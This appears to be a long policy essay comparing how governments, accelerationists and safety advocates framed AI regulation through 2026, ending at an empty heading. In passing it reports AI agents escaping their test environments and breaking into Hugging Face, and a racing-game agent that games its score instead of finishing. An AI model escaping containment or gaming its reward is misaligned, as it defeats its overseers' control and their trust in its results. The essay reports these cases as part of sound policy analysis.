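In February 2025, days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the added job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Kraus found that the G7 leaders' statement on AI and prosperity that month did not contain the word "safety".

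Kraus gives several causes for this change, including pressure from the Trump administration, competition with China, lobbying and the growing profits of AI companies. None of these causes is an accident or a new discovery about risk. He acknowledges that the British renaming may have been mostly branding, and the institute kept testing frontier models under its new name.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows what survived. Its section on red tape says that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". But other passages come closer to a safety-as-enabler argument than anything in the Bletchley Declaration:

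- On interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, the plan says that nobody can reliably predict what a frontier model will do, and that this makes AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme to fix this, so that the government can use AI more fully.
- On evaluation, it says that tests can measure whether AI is reliable enough for regulated industries. It also partly blames distrust and a lack of clear standards for slow adoption in fields such as health care.
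- On security, it asks CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks, working with their developers.

The plan was a set of recommendations, so it created no duties for developers and carried no budget of its own.

### What Newsom signed instead

Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, gives companies and the public a way to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers and allows fines. It also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

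The Governor of California announced the signing under the title *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom said that the law "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves" while the industry continues to thrive. The announcement also says that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. Newsom's earlier veto message opened with the same figure, so he used the state's success both as a reason for caution about regulating and as proof that regulation does no harm.

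SB 53 is probably the best example of an official being persuaded by argument, since no AI disaster occurred between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of this bill. He had asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended "trust but verify". But the law also required much less than SB 1047. It made developers describe their precautions without setting a minimum standard for them, and the state did not check their tests.

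### How a hacking model changed Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI soon announced its own cybersecurity system, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the two systems reshaped the administration's approach to AI. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". An early draft of the executive order would reportedly have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

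Trump was due to sign a voluntary version on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight, and that Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted".

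On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order. A developer can ask the government to assess a model, and the National Security Agency uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The draft had allowed 90 days. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

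The events of those weeks suggest that Mythos prompted the order and that the race with China kept it voluntary. Trump's officials had been hearing arguments for testing before release since 2023, but they acted only once a model could break into ordinary software. The race with China may also be why the government's window shrank to a month.

The order also puts some of Buterin's defensive acceleration into practice without using the name. It sets up a clearing house, led by the Treasury, in which agencies and companies find software flaws and distribute repairs. It steers grants towards companies that build tools for detecting flaws, and it gives selected defenders access to a dangerous model before the public. A month's head start helps, though many hospitals and small banks take longer than that to install a repair.

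By 3 August the administration had finished the framework the order called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official who confirmed this said nothing about the framework's contents.

The government also has harsher tools than the June order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in an interview that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model the government considered compromised, and that two hours later the company was under export controls, which normally keep technology from foreign rivals. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) notes that The Next Web, which relayed his account, had not independently confirmed it. If his account is accurate, the June order forbids compulsory licensing but has left officials free to stop a particular model overnight, without a published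 standard that other developers could try to meet. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned in June that the government's say over early access could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is challenging in court.

### Self-policing and the fear of Congress

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments that summer. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described its purpose as "tremendous self-policing". The administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies comply, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI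 Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to set AI policy and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what penalty, if any, companies would face for ignoring the instruction. The Justice Department formed its own task force, whose duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

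Michael, the Force's vice-chair, explained its thinking at a conference in California on 4 November. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes him as wanting a framework that makes Americans confident that the companies "are going to do the right thing". Without one, he said, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry".

This is the backlash argument, made by an administration that had resisted AI rules for two years. CNAS used the same prediction to ask for new safeguards. Michael, who had said earlier that existing laws were "more than sufficient", instead promised to publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies "in the next week or two". A list might correct a public belief that AI companies are above the law, but it wouldn't make their models fail less often. Those two weeks ended on 18 November, and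 there is no sign in the press that the Force has published it.

Congress is also less able to kill the industry than Michael implied. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. He wants stronger rules, and cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. But to override a presidential veto, Democrats would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

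### Ten million dollars

CAISI, the office best placed to give Americans confidence, has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At the revenue reported in August, OpenAI takes in $10 million in a little over two hours.

The centre has no permanent head. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In July it published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but by August Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while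 critics fear that politics will shape its findings.

Sayash Kapoor, a skeptic who regards AI as a normal technology, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave, even when they only book a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A standard method would help both buyers and regulators, and developing one is ordinary work for a standards agency. The centre's small budget is therefore the best single measure of how far Washington has accepted the trust argument.

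### Auditors in California, a declaration in Dublin

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state and stay independent of the companies they audit. SB 813 lets the best of them apply for a state credential as "independent verification organizations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, developers don't have to hire these organizations, but an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm done by a model.

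This is the closest any government has come to adopting the argument that rules build markets. The state vouches for the inspector, and a developer benefits from paying for an inspection, though the benefit may be small because nobody knows how much weight a court will give an audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because it expected a separate California system to fragment the rules, while OpenAI supported them.

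The laws' backers talked more about danger than about markets. On the day Newsom signed SB 813, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that people had learned "just this week" that AI agents "pose real threats to humanity". The incidents probably sped up the bill but didn't inspire it, since McNerney had introduced it well before that week. On 18 September Newsom ordered his officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and ask experts for stronger measures.

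The experts' proposals, published on 18 November, would let the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order an emergency shutdown, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. It also reports a proposal that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that auditors don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they judge. A surcharge on auditors' fees would pay for CalCompute, the part of SB 53 meant to spread AI's benefits.

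Nick Maduros, the official responsible for the report, calls safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The remark fits the audits better than the cap on AI that improves itself, which would deliberately slow one kind of innovation because of the risk of catastrophe. The proposals are not yet law, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on them with the legislature in January.

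European governments kept emphasizing trust. At an AI summit in October 2026, they signed the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence. The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS* reports that Ireland's minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, said adoption and trust had to go hand in hand, and that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the summer's incidents undermined trust. "Sovereign" is the newer word and usually means relying less on foreign technology. The declaration therefore combines the argument about trust with one about competition, including with the United States.

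### Which framings travelled

Governments took up the security argument more than any other. Biden used it as the legal basis for his reporting requirement, Britain renamed its institute after it, and Trump gave it as the reason for his June order. Governments already have agencies, budgets and emergency powers for security, so officials can act on the argument without a new law. Few people in either American party oppose it.

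But a focus on security brings secrecy, which works against the trust argument. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is reliable can't read a classified test of its hacking ability. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Most buyers and users would encounter failures in those areas.

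Officials almost everywhere talk about trust, but only the European Union has based broad duties on it, and California's existing laws mostly require disclosure. Competitiveness has usually been an argument for weaker rules, as with the general-purpose rules in Europe, SB 1047 and the May draft in Washington. The safety advocates' own version of that argument, in which safer American AI beats Chinese AI, is now found mainly in the Action Plan and in CAISI's comparisons with DeepSeek. Schumer in 2023 and Michael in 2026 took up the fear of a backlash, but this has so far produced only a framework and a promise of a list.

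Governments hardly took up the claim that alignment research pays for itself. Only the Action Plan's passage on interpretability comes near it, and even that calls for government funding of the research.

In the table, "argument" means officials acted without a triggering event, and "event" means a new capability, an incident or sudden public alarm came first. Most cases involved some of both, so the last column is a judgement about which mattered more.

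| Measure | Official words | Binding duty | Money and staff | What moved officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK white paper and safety institute, 2023 | Trust speeds adoption | None | £100 million at first | Argument for the paper, event (ChatGPT) for the money |
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations, 2023–24 | Safety alongside innovation | None | Some countries set up institutes | Event (ChatGPT) |
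| Schumer's SAFE framework, 2023 | Without safety, innovation stalls | None | None | Event (ChatGPT) |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Benefits require reducing risks | Reports on the largest models, until January 2025 | A small testing institute | Event (ChatGPT) |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Trust speeds uptake | Yes, for high-risk uses and general-purpose models | EU and national regulators | Argument |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | False security, harm to innovation | Prevented one | None | Argument |
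| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Reliable AI is easier to use in defence | None | No new budget | Argument (race with China) |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Public trust and a thriving industry | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents | Little | Argument, plus a lighter bill |
| US June order and August framework, 2026 | Security without losing the lead | None | Existing security agencies | Event (Mythos) |
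| California's audit laws, 2026 | Independent checks on risk | On auditors, not developers | State registry from 2027 | Argument, then events (agent incidents) |
| White House accord, 2026 | Self-policing | None | None from the government | Event (agent incidents) |
| Dublin Declaration, 2026 | Trust, adoption and sovereignty | None | None known | Argument, with incidents as support |
| California's November proposals, 2026 | Two sides of the same coin | Proposed only | Proposed surcharge on audits | Event (agent incidents) |

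## Why accelerationists reject the argument

Governments have mostly adopted the language of trust without imposing the duties that go with it, and accelerationists want to keep it that way. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety." He added that this didn't mean abandoning safety concerns. But he said that when a huge company asks for safety rules, a government should consider whether they would benefit the public or the company.

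Accelerationists object to tests, licences and delays that a government imposes before anyone has suffered harm, though few object to reliable products. They think these measures do more damage than safety advocates admit, and that regulation ruined the nuclear power industry.

### Who gains from the rules

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) compares AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the "bootleggers" got rich by selling it illegally. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want protection from start-ups.

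Marc Andreessen's argument works even if the "Baptists", who sincerely fear AI, are right about the danger. He thinks the "bootleggers", who would profit from regulation, get the rules they want because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger.

The example is weaker than it looks, because several of the largest banks grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed. But Congress did decide in 2018 that the law was too burdensome for mid-sized banks, and raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

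Andreessen also says that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that test he is one too, since his firm invests in start-ups that new rules might burden. He accepts that attacking motives isn't enough, and goes on to argue that AI is code that people own and control, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This does little to answer people who worry about losing control of AI, because it doesn't have to be alive to do things like break into Hugging Face, as agents did in 2026.

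### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to their own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for most of the new state rules that he thought were hurting start-ups.

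He was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the essay behind the dispute, compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". As evidence, Clark cited signs that Anthropic's latest model sometimes seemed aware of what it was. He also recalled an AI player in a 2016 boat-racing game that never finished the race because it could score more points by driving in circles and setting itself on fire.

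Clark could easily have made an accelerationist suspicious when he said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that some crisis would surely come. But the rules he asked for were about disclosure, and he didn't ask for a licence or a pause. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor harm to children and users' mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems.

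Dario Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He points out that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also says that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

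The exemption addresses most of the objection about start-ups, but not all of the objection about competition. Suppose the law costs each company it covers $10 million a year. A company just above the threshold would pay about 2% of its revenue, while Anthropic, whose revenue was then about $7 billion a year, would pay about 0.14%. The law could therefore still favour the largest companies over those trying to catch up with them.

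However, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53. If the law favored incumbents, one would expect the others to have wanted it too. This evidence is weaker now that OpenAI has supported California's audit laws.

Sacks renewed his criticism in August 2026, warning that an AI regulator would be like the state offices that license drivers, with models waiting in long queues while China went ahead (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair point about rules in general, but opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Amodei thinks this cost concentrates AI in a few companies, and Sacks thinks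 a regulator would concentrate it further.

### Trust that comes from use

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for decades for "permissionless innovation", which means that inventors shouldn't need approval before they create something. He calls the alternative the "mother, may I" approach, as quoted in R Street's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that requiring permission leads to fewer services, worse goods and higher prices. He would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws against specific abuses.

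On this view, people learn to trust a product by using it and by leaving sellers who let them down. Americans began typing their card numbers into websites in the 1990s, although no agency had approved the sites. Use also uncovers faults that tests miss. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. If the developer releases the system and people give it a million tasks a day, about 100 such mistakes will turn up on the first day.

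If a developer learns about a fault after 100 mistakes that cost $20 each, the lesson costs $2,000. If each mistake costs $10 million, the same lesson costs $1 billion. Learning from use is therefore an excellent method for most software but a terrible one for software that runs a power grid. It also requires someone to track the results, which nobody did for stents.

The law professor Neil Richards gave the usual reply to Thierer when he told the House Judiciary Committee that law enables innovation by stabilising the market and giving consumers the trust they need to adopt something new. Online shopping partly supports him. Federal law had limited a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50 since 1970, so shoppers could try it knowing that somebody else would pay for most of the damage. But that law didn't require anyone to approve a website, so the example supports liability rules better than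 it supports tests before release.

Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats may cover more than he would like, since the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview seems to qualify.

The government's response to Mythos gave accelerationists their best recent evidence against gatekeepers. President Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licensing, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a licensing system in practice. Within weeks the administration had revoked access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Kahn's newsletter describes the Fable measure more narrowly, as a temporary restriction on foreign access. Safety advocates could accept all of this and conclude that the tests need published standards and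 independent testers.

### What a late cure costs

Accelerationists' strongest moral argument is that delay kills people. Andreessen's manifesto, quoted in Fortune (2023), calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Kevin Frazier, who teaches AI law at the University of Texas, makes the argument more calmly in *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*. He used to think that preventing catastrophe mattered most. He now thinks that safety rules cause definite harm today to prevent speculative harm later, and that this harm includes the death of a child whose cure came too late.

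Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year, and AI will help scientists find a drug that prevents 60% of those deaths. Each year the drug is late, 300,000 people die whom it would have saved. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, would lead to about 35,000 of these deaths if it held up the drug by the full six weeks.

A delay in releasing a new model probably wouldn't delay a drug by the same amount, because scientists would go on using the previous model in the meantime and the drug would still need years of trials. If the drug arrived only four days late, about 3,300 more people would die. That is still a terrible number, and better models might help to find many such drugs.

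The calculation also assumes that the delay does nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. There are about 8 billion people, so a one-year delay that leads to 300,000 deaths would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it cut the risk of human extinction by one in 27,000. Andreessen hopes for far more than one drug. If AI could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths, and it would have to cut the risk by about one in 270 to make up for them.

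Many safety advocates think a year of delay, used well, would cut the risk by more than that, while many accelerationists think it would cut the risk by almost nothing. Nobody can measure the reduction. People who also count future generations will accept a delay for a much smaller cut in risk. But if the delay let a more careless developer take the lead, it would lead to deaths and also raise the risk.

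In reply to Andreessen, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The 2023 pause letter did target only the most powerful general models, but this is a partial answer at best, since scientists use general models too. A better reply to Frazier is that the harm from delayed cures is also a forecast. Nobody knows which cures a delayed model would have found, so he is comparing two uncertain outcomes and calling one certain.

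### Why going faster might be safer

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, question whether slowing down reduces risk at all. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* summarises their paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, whose argument has four steps:

1. At each level of technology, there is some chance per year of a disaster that ends civilisation.
2. Faster progress means spending fewer years at each dangerous level.
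3. Progress also makes people richer. Extra spending money then matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more of it for safety.
4. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as pollution has in many countries that grew rich. Faster progress brings the safer period closer.

Suppose a society must pass through ten dangerous levels and faces a 1% chance of disaster in each year it spends at any of them. Its total chance of disaster is about 18% if it takes 20 years to pass through them all, and about 5% if it takes five.

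This works only if the danger builds up with time, as it does with an existing nuclear arsenal, where each year brings another chance of war. But many safety advocates think the main danger from AI comes when a developer first runs a more capable system. If each of ten new systems brings a 1% chance of disaster, however long the developer waits, the total risk is about 10%. If developers in a hurry test less and the chance rises to 3% per system, the total is about 26%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration could raise the total risk if speed itself were dangerous enough or government policies were bad enough.

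The third step depends on someone spending the new wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, a planner does this for all of society. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, there is no planner, and two evenly matched teams take no precautions. Real governments and companies fall somewhere between the two models.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell recommend managing risks and adopting good safety measures along the way, which many safety advocates could accept, though not those who want a delay. Using a different model, the economist Chad Jones reaches the more cautious conclusion that even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction if people are as averse to risk as most seem to be. He makes an exception if AI helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the danger of dying. If Jones is right, accelerationists should base their case on medicine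 rather than economic growth.

### Whether warnings cause the backlash

Safety advocates warn that an accident would turn the public against AI. Frazier thinks the warnings themselves may do this without an accident. He accepts Jeffrey Ding's theory that a country wins by spreading a technology, and argues that people who insist on a negative view of AI threaten to undermine its adoption. Frazier's *In defense of AI optimism* adds that AI's benefits depend on politicians with enough support to try new rules, institutions able to test new ways of working, and founders who can raise money. He expects none of these if pessimism is everywhere, so he wants people to challenge "prophets of doom".

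In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI and for making business harder for AI companies. Amodei replied that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", which "a glitzy marketing campaign" couldn't fix. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

Three Mile Island gives Frazier some support, because a film had primed the public for alarm. People who have spent years hearing that AI could kill everyone might react the same way to a small accident.

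However, AI use has grown despite public distrust, which is evidence against his claim that alarm prevents adoption, and equally against the claim that adoption requires trust. Baker's worry about opposition to data centres is more plausible, but the concerns people state include electricity bills, which have little to do with Amodei's warnings.

Frazier's own examples of useful risk-taking include the seat belt. He praises the officials, who were warning people about car crashes, for continuing to push for it even though the public doubted that it worked and resisted the rules.

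### Money and elections

Accelerationists have put a great deal of money behind these arguments. Leading the Future, a super-PAC, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and its first backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Super-PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super-PAC that spent heavily against a few critics and so persuaded the rest of Congress to leave the industry alone.

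In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argued in spring 2026 that the method of frightening politicians was failing for AI. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in Manhattan who was responsible for New York's fairly moderate AI safety law. The attacks made him better known and brought him donations. Leicht thought Bores might still lose, but pointed out that a group trying to frighten politicians needs defeats that its attacks clearly caused.

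In an earlier essay, Leicht explained that Fairshake had an easier task because few voters care about cryptocurrency, so a politician loses nothing by giving in. Many voters care about AI because of jobs and children's safety, and a politician can gain votes by standing up to technology companies. He also thinks Sacks attacks safety advocates partly because he loses nothing by it, since no Republican senator belongs to their movement, whereas several powerful Republicans worry about jobs.

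The accelerationists' main request has been federal pre-emption, a national law that would override state AI laws. In July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By October 2026 Congress had passed neither pre-emption nor a safety law, while California had passed several safety laws. Democrats then won the House and the Senate in November. That isn't simply a defeat for Leading the Future, which backs candidates in both parties. Counting its winners would prove little, because a group with that much money can support people who were going to win anyway. But its purpose was to make politicians afraid to regulate AI, and it has evidently not done so in California.

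Leicht sympathises with much of the accelerationist case, but his main criticism is that stalling leaves accelerationists without a policy. When an accident or an election forces Congress to act, he expects politicians to use ideas that accelerationists had no part in developing. He is making the backlash argument to accelerationists, who usually reject it.

### The split in September 2026

In October 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, publicly sided with Sacks against Anthropic. Eleven months later, when Amodei called for companies to pace the development of frontier AI, Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman also agreed. Sacks had attacked Amodei's views on regulation a month earlier, and President Trump rejected any slowdown.

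Neither Musk nor Altman was a complete convert, since Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and Altman had signed the statement about extinction two months later. Still, their support made it harder to dismiss a slowdown as the idea of people who don't build anything. It also put OpenAI in an odd position, because its chief executive was endorsing a slower pace while its president had helped fund the main group opposing new rules.

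In a 2023 essay, Andreessen predicted that the heads of leading AI companies would seek a cartel. Accelerationists can cite this to explain why three of them were now agreeing that everyone should slow down. Safety advocates can reply that OpenAI's chief executive had a more obvious reason to change his tone, because the company's agents had broken out of their test environment that summer.

Who bears the burden of caution helps distinguish these explanations. A cartel would want rules that burden newcomers more than its members. When OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it bore the burden itself and left its rivals free to continue. A licence that every developer needed would be much better evidence for Andreessen's view.

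## Whether the argument concedes too much

Some safety advocates dislike safety-as-enabler arguments as much as accelerationists do, but for the opposite reason. They think that anyone who defends caution by promising growth, or victory over China, abandons the only reason strong enough to stop a dangerous project when stopping would mean sacrificing those goals.

### Racing safely or not racing

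Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks that people who call themselves safety advocates now want incompatible things. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) describes two camps. Camp A considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely, while Camp B thinks nobody should be racing to build it. Members of both camps signed the 2023 statement about extinction. In 2025 Tegmark invited the chief executives of the American frontier AI companies to sign a new statement, but none did. It called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

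A commenter who seems to work at OpenAI reasonably objected to the statement because nobody has agreed on what "superintelligence" means, and a ban might push companies or governments to develop it in secret.

Camp B objects that using the race with China as an argument for safety makes the race look necessary. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer precautions the more they fear a rival's success. An advocate who wins money for testing by alarming a senator about China may therefore add to the danger the tests are supposed to find. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic, which hopes its example will start a "race to the top" on safety. He thinks Anthropic has to stay near the front to set that example, and so pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful.

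Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have the most extreme reason for refusing to race, and they want an international halt instead. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects everyone on Earth to die shortly afterwards. If he is right, it doesn't matter whether the United States wins the race or whether hospitals trust the product.

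PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, distrusts AI companies as messengers. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigners learned not to let industry "set the narrative", and that all frontier AI companies are in the same race to the bottom.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, rejects the idea that people have to choose a side, because someone can work for an international agreement and also prepare for the chance that there won't be one. This seems right as far as it goes, but the paper also says that much more money goes into preparing for the race than into stopping it.

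### What the listener isn't told

A government that treats AI as a security problem looks for spies, hackers and terrorists. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the model itself, which could be dangerous even without an attacker. Critics therefore thought that renaming the British and American safety institutes narrowed the subject, although the British one continued to test frontier models.

The charge of concealment is more serious. In 2025 Soares urged people working on AI policy to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is, because listeners take a concern less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. AE Studio did the opposite by leaving its doubts about superintelligence out of its essay for conservatives. An advocate who gives only the commercial reason also risks losing the listener's trust later. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in a survey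 quoted by Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives.

Advocates can honestly give a true reason that isn't their main one, as long as they also state the main one. Berger and Oehlsen, for example, argue that safety helps progress and say in the same essay that they spend most of their effort on worst cases.

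### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026 is a good test of the charge that companies drop safety once it slows their growth. The policy, which dates from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level needed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

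In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it did so "at reasonable costs". Later levels looked much more expensive. Anthropic (2026) said some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. For example, the research organisation RAND describes a security standard strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

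The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still contains a promise to delay in two situations, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out in an appendix:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
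- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic loses fairly little by waiting when it is well ahead or when its rivals bear the same losses. It would lose the most by pausing when a careless rival is close behind, and the policy doesn't require a pause then. Critics predicted this pattern.

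Anthropic defends the change on safety grounds, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. That may be true, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the same decision, so an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

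The case is also awkward for the critics. Anthropic justified its pledge to pause by the danger of catastrophe, as the critics would want, and gave it up anyway. It kept the filters, which it could afford. Nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, and earlier versions of the policy already let Anthropic revise it if other developers didn't follow. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, but he gives it credit for saying so openly.

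In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Its six-week delay in November shows that it will sometimes pause without a rule requiring it, but it can also choose not to.

### How much risk growth is worth

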